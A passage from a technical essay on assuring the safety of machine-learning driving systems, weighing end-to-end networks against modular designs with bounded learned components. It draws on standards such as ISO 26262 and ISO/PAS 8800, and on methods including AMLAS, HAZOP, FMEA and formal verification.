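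### What changes when a network is retrained

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether networks that behave alike also become alike inside. Mutlu trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

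He compared their internal activity using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that equals 1 when two layers represent a set of images in matching ways. His measure of the remaining difference averages the score over two layers:

*H* = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂) ÷ 2

In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. *H* averaged 0.139 in those pairs, and it didn't shrink with more training. In a separate run of five pairs, it was 0.190 after 50,000 further training steps.

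These results support the stability premise only in a weaker form. An *H* of 0.139 means an average similarity of about 0.86, so the change is far from arbitrary. Mutlu also froze the networks and trained a simple new classifier on the internal activity of each. With 500 examples of every digit, the two classifiers' accuracies differed by no more than half a percentage point. The information was still present but arranged differently, so an engineer who had built a monitor to read one network's internal activity would probably have to refit it for the other.

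After 10,000 steps, the networks were wrong on about 1.4% and 1.5% of the images and disagreed on 2.7%. They would have disagreed on 2.9% if they had never made a mistake on the same image, so if these figures cover the same images, the networks also made nearly all their mistakes on different ones. Gottschalk and colleagues found far more overlap, with a correlation close to 0.60, but even then, another network could avoid up to 40% of one network's mistakes. A retrained taxi could therefore miss different pedestrians even if it missed them exactly as often as before.

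Mutlu's networks were tiny, and he varied the order of training rather than the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), runs that differed only in their seed developed markedly different internal maps early in training, and the differences persisted. The paper links these differences to how well each network generalised after fine-tuning. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training task leaves open which of many networks will result, and networks that pass the same test can behave differently elsewhere.

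Retraining the same driving network can change how it behaves, as papers have reported since at least 2019. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports training one end-to-end network twelve times with different seeds. In dense simulated traffic, its success rate could change by up to 42%. Starting from weights already trained on ordinary photographs cut the variation from 23% to 4% on empty roads, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports starting the same kind of network from such weights every time, so only the random sampling of the data differed. The best run still had double the average success rate of the worst.

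Newer systems vary less, although the results are mixed. *PRISM* (2026) describes retraining VAD, a modular end-to-end planner, three times. Its planned paths led to a collision within three seconds in 1.10% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points. *PRISM* criticizes the usual practice of publishing results from a single run, which makes it hard to tell progress from luck. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a closed-loop driving score of 96.52, plus or minus 0.65, over three seeds, so its 0.60-point improvement over a comparable system is within the variation between seeds. In *CLOVER* (2026), three training runs differed by less than 0.02 points on the NAVSIM driving benchmark.

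The *CLOVER* result is good evidence that a well-designed training process can give a repeatable average. It is weak evidence about the taxi's rare failures, because two versions with the same average can fail in different scenes. *CLOVER* analyzes proposed paths in 12,146 scenes. Even a perfect record on that many independent encounters would only support a failure probability below about 1 in 4,000, whereas the taxi's limit is 1 in 10 million.

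How much retraining changes a network also depends on whether it starts from the beginning or continues from the existing network, as a manufacturer may choose to do. All of these experiments compare separate training runs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning language models reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. If driving networks behave the same way, small updates may preserve much of the internal structure, and "arbitrarily" would fit only a network trained again from the beginning.

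### Whether the structure is readable

In 2017 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone could interpret a large network. Researchers have since made much progress, mostly on language models. The basic unit they study is the neuron, which adds up its inputs and produces one number. For years many researchers thought that neurons mixed unrelated concepts, partly because one neuron had been found to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

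Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, concludes that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

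An assessor who understands each neuron may still not understand the network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each step to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. An assessor would therefore have more parts to follow in a larger model.

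Interpretability methods can also find structure that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that common methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

Another problem is that one network can have several descriptions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break the first one's activity into simpler features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), when only the autoencoder's random seed changed, 91.8% of the features matched with 512 features, but 54.5% matched with 32,768. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares many such runs and concludes that individual features are unstable, but the larger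 spaces they span together reappear. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the original network. Descriptions based on neurons may also be about as simple, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

This evidence doesn't show that the structure stays the same after retraining. Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size, but their neurons represented different categories. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. A document that listed the parts of one version would be wrong about the other.

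### Whether a requirement can apply to it

Suppose researchers examine the taxi's network and find a neuron that responds to pedestrians, and that it reappears whenever the team retrains the network. The engineer might then try to apply the old detection requirement to this neuron, requiring it to respond to every pedestrian within 50 metres.

But the car's safety might not depend on this neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. If the same is true of how the taxi's network represents pedestrians, the taxi could brake correctly while this neuron is inactive, because other neurons carry the same information. It could also fail to brake while the neuron responds strongly. In the modular taxi, planning received information about pedestrians only through detection's reports, so a missed report meant no braking. For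 the neuron, someone would have to test by experiment whether braking depends on it, and repeat the test for each new version of the network.

Success is also hard to define. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a week-long seminar of safety, aviation, automotive and machine-learning specialists. It notes that engineers write requirements about things like pedestrians, whereas a network recognises objects as collections of pixels, and calls the mapping between the two an open challenge. The natural test would be to use a neuron as a pedestrian detector and count its errors. When Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons usually did less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

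Even with a precise requirement, the team could not repair only the part of the network that violated it. If a separate detector fails, its supplier can improve it and test it again before putting it back. With a single network, the team would have to change the whole network's training and then check everything else the network does.

The 2017 argument therefore doesn't depend on its strongest premise, that retraining changes a network's internals arbitrarily. The evidence for that premise is weak, and a lot of information clearly survives retraining. But the safety analysis requires parts that engineers can specify, measure and replace separately, and a network could be readable and fairly stable without having any such parts. Interpretability could still help the taxi's team investigate a failure or choose better tests.

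### Whether modular systems are any better

One objection is that modular cars also fail in ways that no component analysis finds. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a street where school has just let out and a bus is waiting. Perception can correctly report that the road ahead is clear, and a planner designed to drive at the speed limit on clear roads can work as designed. But the car is still going too fast, because children may run out between parked cars. Understanding the situation takes perception, prediction and planning together, so the failure doesn't belong to any one of them.

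Modules can also depend on each other in a circle. A car might predict that a pedestrian will wait because it plans to keep driving, and keep driving because it predicts that she will wait. Ullrich and colleagues warn that checking modules separately is not enough here, because the result can be wrong even when every value passed between them is permissible.

When a modular system has only a few simple interfaces, engineers can see how prediction and planning interact. They can record the prediction and the plan, notice when each depends on the other, and require planning to allow for a pedestrian who doesn't wait. This gets harder as designers add more connections to improve the driving, and a heavily connected modular system may be nearly as hard to analyse as a single network.

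A deeper objection is that the boundaries between components are conventions. People divided driving into detection, prediction and planning to suit their teams and tools, but the task doesn't require that division. Troubitsyna and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system, and want performance measures attached to requirements rather than components. By that standard, the taxi's requirement to brake 14 metres before a pedestrian is better than any requirement on detection, because it concerns what happens to her.

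Engineers can calculate with I-beams and bolts even though their sizes are also conventional. A boundary is useful if everyone agrees on what information crosses it, someone can measure that information, and the rest of the car depends on it. The last condition is the one to check, because when a planner can also receive information by another route, an assessor can no longer tell from a correct list of pedestrians what the planner acted on.

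The most worrying objection to a tidy decomposition is that it can make people confident without good reason. Troubitsyna and colleagues warn against claiming that redundant parts are diverse without proof that they are sufficiently dissimilar. In the taxi's own fault tree, a shared cause behind 1% of each channel's failures put the car far over its limit. An assessor who saw only the neat tree and its failure figures could easily approve a dangerous car.

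The end-to-end taxi avoids that particular mistake because nobody claims that its channels are independent, but low sun and spray can still defeat its camera and lidar together. The modular analysis records the assumption of independence at a particular gate with a particular number, so a sceptical assessor can demand evidence for it. That helps only if someone does ask. A modular car whose assessor accepts the fault tree on trust could well be more dangerous than an end-to-end car with a long record of safe driving.

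## Confining learning to a bounded component

The taxi's fault tree relied on a pedestrian detector with a stated task and a measured failure rate. Two guides explain how to build such a component. The first is AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a stop-sign detector. The second is the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which adapts each phase of the V model to machine learning.

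AMLAS has six stages, in which the team sets the scope, writes safety requirements for the model, manages the data, trains the model, verifies it and deploys it. The team also builds a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the component is safe enough for its use. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for their emergency-braking system and reported an output of 34 pieces of evidence. The top claim of the argument is that the component meets the safety requirements derived from the analysis of the whole vehicle. The team assumes that those requirements are right, so even with a perfect AMLAS safety case for the taxi's detector, someone else would still have to justify the 50-metre range.

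### Choosing a task for learning

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, by researchers at Waterloo, proposes allowing machine learning only where ordinary code can't do the job. At the start of development, engineers would check whether they can specify each safety requirement completely. If they can, they must write conventional code for it. Detecting all pedestrians within 10 metres qualifies for learning because nobody can list everything that makes something a pedestrian. Engineers would have to use conventional code to detect all obstacles within 10 metres, since lidar or radar with conventional signal processing can find solid objects without identifying them.

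A team can often shrink the learned part in this way. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a programmed obstacle detector may be all the car needs to avoid hitting people. This isn't enough when the car has to treat people differently from things, such as when a collision is unavoidable and it must choose what to hit. The broader requirement can also conflict with the taxi's second safety goal, because a lidar that reports every object may report a drifting plastic bag, and the goal forbids hard braking for that.

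Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, object to treating machine learning as a matter for individual software units. They want the work to start when the team first defines the system and its hazards, and they mention an earlier study that found 1,470 hazards that could affect computer-vision algorithms. AMLAS partly meets their objection, since its first input is the vehicle's safety analysis. The disagreement is about when planning begins. Radlak and colleagues' method doesn't cover end-to-end driving either.

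### Why a training set is an incomplete specification

In 2012 Spanfelner and colleagues, studying driver assistance under ISO 26262, asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. According to the National Academies, training examples take the place of such a specification for a learned component.

No dataset can contain every possible image. A high-definition colour image consists of about 6.2 million numbers. If each number can take 256 values, the number of possible images has about 15 million digits. Nearly all of those images would be noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to collect. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) develops the same stop-sign detector example further, with a set of about 52,000 images.

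A written rule applies to every case that fits its terms, including cases nobody has thought of, but a labelled image gives the right answer only for that image. For inputs that fall between two training images, the team has to assume that the network interpolates sensibly and gives an answer between theirs. According to the National Academies, safety depends on this assumption, which some learning algorithms have trouble satisfying. They give the example of a network that was supposed to tell bears from dogs and had come to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Its training images were consistent with both that rule and the one its designers wanted, and nothing in the data determined which one it would learn.

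For the same reason, low error on the training set proves little. Training adjusts the network until it fits those examples, so the fit can't serve as a check on the training.

### Fixing the interface

Before training, the team has to decide what goes into the component and what comes out. Hawkins defines the input both by the roads, weather and signs the car will meet and by properties of the data, such as the size and resolution of the images. A conventional pre-processing step can then reject images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and the vehicle can switch to a safe state when this happens. The network's designers can therefore assume that such images never reach it.

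The stop-sign detector outputs the corners of a box around each object and a label for its contents. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* notes that if only the box is safety-critical, the label doesn't need the same rigour. Whether the label is safety-critical depends on how the rest of the car uses it. If the taxi's prediction component predicts different movements for pedestrians and cyclists, a wrong label can cause a crash.

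The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) says a team may demand less of the learned component if a conventional component duplicates its work or a person can step in. AMLAS adds that the team must then allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

### Partial specifications and data requirements

To supplement the examples, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* asks for the strongest partial specification the team can find. It treats the component as a function *F* that turns an input *I* into an output *F*(*I*), and writes a requirement as a precondition and a postcondition:

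for every *I*, if *I* satisfies *pre*, then (*I*, *F*(*I*)) must satisfy *post*

A specification constrains the output for every input, which no set of examples can do. A complete specification permits exactly one output for each input, while a partial one may permit several.

Being within a height limit is a necessary condition for being a pedestrian, so a height check can only rule detections out. Other conditions are sufficient. For example, an upright figure with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head in the right places is almost certainly a person. Checking for such a figure can confirm a detection but can't rule one out, because a wheelchair user is a pedestrian who doesn't fit that description.

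Another kind of requirement says how the output should respond when the input changes. If *g* is a change that shouldn't matter, such as moving the whole picture one pixel to the right, then a classifier should satisfy

*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*)

For a detector that draws boxes, the box should move too. If *g*′ is the matching change to the output, the requirement becomes *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *g*′(*F*(*I*)). Engineers can test this on unlabelled images, because they only compare the network's output on the original image with its output on the changed one. However, a useless detector can easily pass the test, since one that never reports anyone is also consistent.

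These specifications have what the paper calls a grounding problem. "Leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". Engineers can work around this by describing a body as a flexible wire frame that software fits to an image, but they still need examples to tune such a model.

The rest of the specification has to come from requirements on the data. Paterson and colleagues group these requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Relevance means that the data resemble the inputs the component will receive in use, and accuracy mostly concerns the labels. The AMLAS guidance cites a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled disagreements over labels by discussion rather than by majority vote. Balance concerns the number of examples of each kind, and completeness is whether the examples cover the expected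 conditions.

Hawkins shows, partly unintentionally, how demanding these requirements are. His car will drive in Britain, but his images come from Germany. The team removes signs that don't apply in Britain, but this doesn't add the missing British signs. The set has 43 classes, and one of his requirements calls for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. Another calls for samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. With three or four levels of each, there are 1,728 combinations. If all of them could occur for all 43 classes, the team would need at least 74,304 images, more than it has. Hawkins fills some gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare.

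### Setting error targets

Paterson and colleagues begin by deciding how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car passes in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing a given sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the team can work out how many of those frames must contain a detection. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames.

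At 30 frames a second, a false sign in 1% of frames would mean one every three or four seconds. The car can't stop each time, so its decision software has to wait for matching detections in several frames. The requirement therefore only makes sense with an assumption about how errors in neighbouring frames are related.

That assumption can matter more than the error rate. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car fails to brake only if the detector misses her ten times in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability is

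0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

If the misses are fully correlated, the detector sees the pedestrian either in all ten frames or in none, and the probability of missing her in every frame is 10%, a billion times higher than if the misses were independent. The taxi's budget for detection was 4 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter, so the detector is 400 times better than it needs to be if its misses are independent, but misses pedestrians at 2.5 million times the budgeted rate if they are fully correlated. A little correlation is enough to exceed the budget. If something hides the pedestrian throughout one encounter in a thousand, such as a coat that matches the wall behind her, the probability is at least 10⁻³, or 25,000 times the budget, and the average miss rate could still be 10%.

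A per-frame target is a poor substitute for a per-encounter target. If the team pools all its frames, a detector could meet the 95% requirement even if it detects nineteen of every twenty stop signs in every frame where they appear and misses the twentieth in all of its frames.

Engineers also have to translate the target into a metric that machine-learning developers use. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right, and how well its boxes fit. Paterson and colleagues require the team to justify the threshold against the original requirements. This justification is needed because a detector that never raised a false alarm but found only 90% of signs could score 0.90 and still fail the 95% requirement. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues consider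 writing traceable requirements for machine learning one of the most significant challenges in assuring it.

A single average also hides which errors are dangerous. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is much less serious than reading it as 70 mph. The National Academies recommend dividing the operational design domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway, and setting a separate accuracy target for each. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it tends to give up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones. Developers can counter this by collecting more data for the dangerous scenarios and penalising errors in them more heavily. The catalogue is easier to complete for an industrial robot, whose surroundings are fairly predictable, than for a car.

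To choose a realistic target, developers plot a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves with the amount of data. If ten times as much data halves the errors, for example, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% would take about 2,000 times as much data. At some point it is cheaper to handle the remaining errors elsewhere in the car than to collect more data, and the team sets the target at the accuracy where it decides to stop.

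### Looking for ways the component can fail

The FMEA of the taxi's camera channel listed wrong outputs and their effects but included little about why a trained detector would produce them. Many of the causes arise during the detector's development, and two methods extend the analysis to that stage.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), which the chemical industry developed in the 1970s. In HAZOP, a team of experts takes each part of a plant, combines a guide word such as "no", "more" or "part of" with a quantity such as flow, and asks what would happen in that case. Qi and colleagues call their version HILLS and try it on an underwater robot that has to find a dock and enter it.

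HILLS divides the analysis into three levels. At the system level, applying the guide word "no" to the link between camera and classifier identifies an erratic trajectory as a possible result, and a second, acoustic guidance system is one way to prevent it. Misclassification can also cause a crash, but an analyst looking only at the robot's parts can't tell where the misclassification came from. The second level therefore covers the model's development, where the analyst finds people mislabelling images, incomplete data, and attackers adding contaminated examples. Qi and colleagues call the accidental problems at this level latent hazards, because they can't hurt anyone until the model is in a machine. The third level covers stages inside the model, such as feature extraction. Qi and colleagues also propose a Bayesian network to link causes across the levels. One case study shows that a team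 can carry out the method, but it is weak evidence that HILLS finds hazards an ordinary HAZOP would miss.

In *The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, apply process FMEA to model development. Car makers use this method to look for weak steps in manufacturing. The paper applies it to eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment. If data collection runs late, for example, the seasons may have changed and the model may learn from outdated scenes. If the clocks of a camera and a lidar are out of sync, the system will combine measurements from different moments.

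For each failure, the team rates how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the ratings. On the usual ten-point scales, ratings of 9, 3 and 8 give a risk priority number of 216. The team uses this number to rank failures, but it can't go into a fault tree because it isn't a probability. Schmitt and colleagues admit that machine-learning experts already know most of the remedies, but argue that these experts tend to apply them after a model has performed badly.

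### Verifying the component

The team that verifies the component should be separate from the one that built it. The National Academies go further than most and want the verification team to write its own data requirements. If the two teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that is some evidence that the requirements are right.

In Hawkins's example, the verifiers add images from the extremes of each condition and combinations that people also find hard, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. They then increase the simulated haze until the detector fails. The detector keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. But the developers also used simulated fog in training, so if both teams simulate fog in the same unrealistic way, the test won't reveal it. The National Academies suggest looking for shortcuts like the snow behind the bears by changing the backgrounds and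 seeing whether the answers change.

These are all tests, and much of the rest of the ISO 26262 toolkit is unavailable even for a small, well-bounded model. Salay and colleagues ruled out 40% of the unit-level techniques for trained models, about 14 techniques that require source code. For example, one forbids using a variable name for more than one purpose, and a network has no variable names. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which engineers go through a design step by step. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state the intent of each technique, such as making the implementation clear to a reader, and let developers find an equivalent.

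Radlak and colleagues read the analysis more favourably. They report that 70% of the techniques the standard highly recommends are usable, directly or with changes. But in the 2017 results, most of the highly recommended techniques that are usable directly belong to the lower ASILs, so they help least with the highest-risk functions.

The 2018 follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, looked at what causes the loss by comparing an uninterpretable component that has a specification with an interpretable one that lacks a specification. It weighted each technique by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends it.

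| Component | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Specified but not interpretable | 26% | 97% |
| Interpretable but not specified | 50% | 52% |

Testing depends mostly on having a specification, because a tester needs to know the right answer. Verification methods such as inspection depend on a readable implementation. A neural pedestrian detector has only a partial specification and is hard to interpret, so both are harder to apply to it. Better interpretability would make some of the verification methods usable again.

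### What formal verification achieved with ACAS Xu

Formal verification proves that a property holds for all inputs in some range, whereas testing checks only a sample. Its best-known success with a neural network is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes.

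Each network has only five inputs, which describe the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft. It has 300 internal neurons, each of which outputs its weighted sum, or zero if that sum is negative. Once it is fixed which neurons output zero, the network becomes a linear function. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. In 2017 Katz and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex that splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. For most of the networks, they proved that the output is never "no conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Some other checks found inputs that violated the property being tested, which is also useful to engineers.

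ACAS Xu was unusually well suited to formal verification. Its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on a few numbers. The table also gave the networks a complete reference to imitate. By the Waterloo test, engineers could program this function, and they had already done so. The networks only saved memory, so formal verification worked best in the case where learning was least necessary.

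Verifiers have since handled image networks with millions of weights, but mostly to prove that small changes to the pixels of a given picture won't change the network's answer. The National Academies consider these classes of change highly restrictive, and in 2025 they judged that the methods did not scale to large networks. A more basic obstacle, which faster solvers won't remove, is that nobody knows how to write "there is a car in this image" as a condition on pixels. A proof about the taxi's camera network could show that its answer is stable near a particular photograph of a pedestrian, but the proof wouldn't cover the next pedestrian the taxi meets.

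### Planning for the errors that remain

Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data could ever reduce the error rate enough for the higher ASILs, so the design has to tolerate mistakes. They suggest using several recognisers with different models and training sets and treating disagreement between them as a warning, or limiting the component to actions known to be safe. The second idea leads to independent runtime checks.

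The National Academies would give every learned component its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when the input is unlike anything in training. Another detector would signal when the car leaves its operational design domain. Both kinds of detector are usually learned, so they make mistakes too. Novelty detectors can miss unusual inputs because a network learns only the features its training task requires. If all the vehicles in the training set differ in shape, the network may represent shape well but not some other property that makes a new vehicle unusual.

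Testing a novelty detector is hard for a similar reason. Once a team has collected examples of something new, it will want to train on them, after which they are no longer new to the system. The team can hold some examples back and measure how many the detector flags, but the result is valid only if future unfamiliar cases resemble those examples, which nobody can check before the car is on the road. The National Academies therefore treat the component as unfinished at launch and require an ongoing process for collecting unfamiliar cases and retraining.

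### What the standards require

| Document | Field | Status | Position on learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Car electronics and software | Second edition 2018; third still in preparation at the end of 2025 | No separate rules for trained models in the second edition |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 | A full development cycle for AI systems |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Published in 2024 | Guidance without binding requirements |
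| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same | Still a draft at the end of 2025 | Requirements to follow on from TR 5469 |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Aviation in Europe | Second issue 2024 | Objectives for AI that assists people or works with them |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Still a draft at the end of 2025 | A joint European and American development process |

For cars, the most specific of these is ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to Hawkins, every safety requirement on the AI system must trace either to the vehicle's needs or to a possible cause of failure, and every dataset requirement must trace to a safety requirement. Each test needs a pass criterion. If the component meets its requirements in only some conditions, its developers must tell the people responsible for the vehicle. This approach is close to AMLAS, and Hawkins helped write both the AMLAS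 guidance and the worked example. Schmitt and colleagues complain that the standards call for rigorous analysis of machine learning without prescribing particular techniques, and they offer the ML FMEA to fill that gap.

None of the published documents in the table made the 2017 restriction a rule. ISO/PAS 8800 encourages a similar approach by requiring developers to allocate safety requirements to AI components and integrate those components step by step in a hierarchy. IEC 61508, the older general functional-safety standard from which ISO 26262 descends, is stricter than anything Salay and colleagues proposed. According to Radlak and colleagues, it recommends against using AI algorithms at all. EASA, the European aviation regulator, limits its guidance based on how much authority the AI has and excludes systems that act without human oversight.

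### How confinement fails

A manufacturer could technically satisfy the 2017 recommendation by labelling a very large network a component. Since the standard's limits on component size are hard to apply to a network, a more practical test is whether engineers can still cover the conditions that affect the output. The stop-sign detector had 1,728 combinations of conditions. If the same component also had to plan the stop, its testers would need to vary the car's speed, the grip of the road and the distance to the car behind. With four levels for each, the total would rise to 110,592. The requirement would also expand from finding the sign, which is one step, to stopping safely at it, which is nearly the safety goal itself, so the team would again be testing the whole car as a black box.

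Confinement can also fail because the team analyses the wrong components. A QM rating exempts a part from the safety work of ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) describes how this exemption can go wrong in a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned perception component decides whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes a parallel road for one, the car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something.

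They rated this hazard S2, E2 and C2. The digits add up to 6, one short of ASIL A, so the hazard is rated QM. In a city where many ordinary roads run beside motorways, an engineer could defend an exposure rating of E3, which would raise the same mistake to ASIL A. Under ISO 21448, the team has to assess the remaining risk even when exposure is low, if someone could be hurt and the situation isn't generally controllable. The QM rating also depends on the driver activating the feature only in the right place, and Abbaspour and colleagues point out that drivers may not know where that is.

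Abbaspour and colleagues propose writing proper requirements for the component, but their draft shows how easily numerical limits can become inconsistent. One requirement asks for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another has the component report its confidence at least five times a second. If it classifies five times a second too, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits are compatible only if the requirements define an error as an episode, however many classifications it affects. The list is offered as a proof of concept, but an assessor would have to settle that definition before testing anything.

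The interface can be faulty even when the component is small and the team has analysed it thoroughly. The stop-sign detector passes on boxes and labels. It also feeds an object database with limited capacity, so the software must merge or discard some objects before they reach the decision component. As Hawkins describes them, neither the boxes nor the database gives the planner the detector's confidence.

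A planner needs to know that. The National Academies give the case of an object 100 metres ahead that the vision system can't identify. The car should slow down and get a better look. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is *L* times as bad as slowing down needlessly, and that slowing down would prevent the collision. If *p* is the probability that the object is a pedestrian, the planner should slow down whenever

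*p* > 1 ÷ *L*

With *L* at 10,000, a one in 10,000 probability that an object is a pedestrian is enough to justify caution. A detector that reports only objects with a probability above one half therefore omits almost every case in which caution would be worthwhile. The planner may meet all its own requirements and still drive straight on, because its input shows an empty road.

Adding a probability to the interface helps only if the probability is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the objects the detector gives a 10% chance of being a pedestrian are pedestrians. Developers can calibrate a model with comparatively little data, but the data have to resemble what the car will encounter. Very small probabilities are harder to check, since a team would need tens of thousands of objects rated at one in 10,000 to see whether the rating is right. The network can also report a probability near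 0% or 100% for a kind of object absent from its training data and be wrong.

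## Estimating what confinement costs in data and performance

With a single network, no engineer has to choose in advance what information passes from the camera to the brakes, so uncertainty about what the camera detected can't be lost at an interface. Whether that advantage justifies giving up separate components depends on how much data each design needs and how well each one drives.

### The case for meaningful parts

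Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argued that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training a system of parts with clear meanings, such as a vehicle detector. Both worked at Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to car makers.

They start from the difficulty that made the taxi so hard to test. Validating that an end-to-end system fails with probability at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and they expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

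A system made of parts can do better if a dangerous failure *g* requires several events, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, to happen together. This is the AND gate of the taxi's fault tree, but the argument asks for less than full independence. It calls *z*₁ "*c*-approximately independent" of *z*₂ if

P(*z*₁ | *z*₂) ≤ *c* × P(*z*₁)

In words, once *z*₂ has happened, *z*₁ is at most *c* times as likely as usual. If each of *T* events meets this condition given the ones before it, then

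P(*g*) ≤ *c*ᵀ × P(*z*₁) × P(*z*₂) × …

With three events of probability 10⁻⁶ each and *c* = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Roughly 3 million failure-free examples would support each of the three probabilities, but testing the combined probability directly would take more than 10¹⁸. Each further event multiplies the number of examples needed for the direct test by nearly a million and adds hardly any to the number needed for separate tests, so the gap grows exponentially with the number of events.

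Their driving example is a car that must not hit other vehicles. Suppose the detector misses one vehicle in 1,000, and one image in 1,000 contains a vehicle in a dangerous position. If the detector misses those vehicles no more often than others, it will miss a dangerously positioned vehicle in at most one image in a million.

The last step goes from the parts to the whole car. As long as all the parts work at least half the time,

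P(car fails) ≤ 2 × (P(*g*₁) + P(*g*₂) + …) + P(car fails | every part works)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the final term is close to zero, and give a burst tyre as an example of what it contains.

### Where the argument is weaker than it looks

How often a vehicle is in the way depends on traffic, so a team can use that rate with any architecture. The taxi's limit per encounter already relies on such a rate, and the limit applied to the single network too. But a team can multiply the failure probabilities of separate components only if the system has them.

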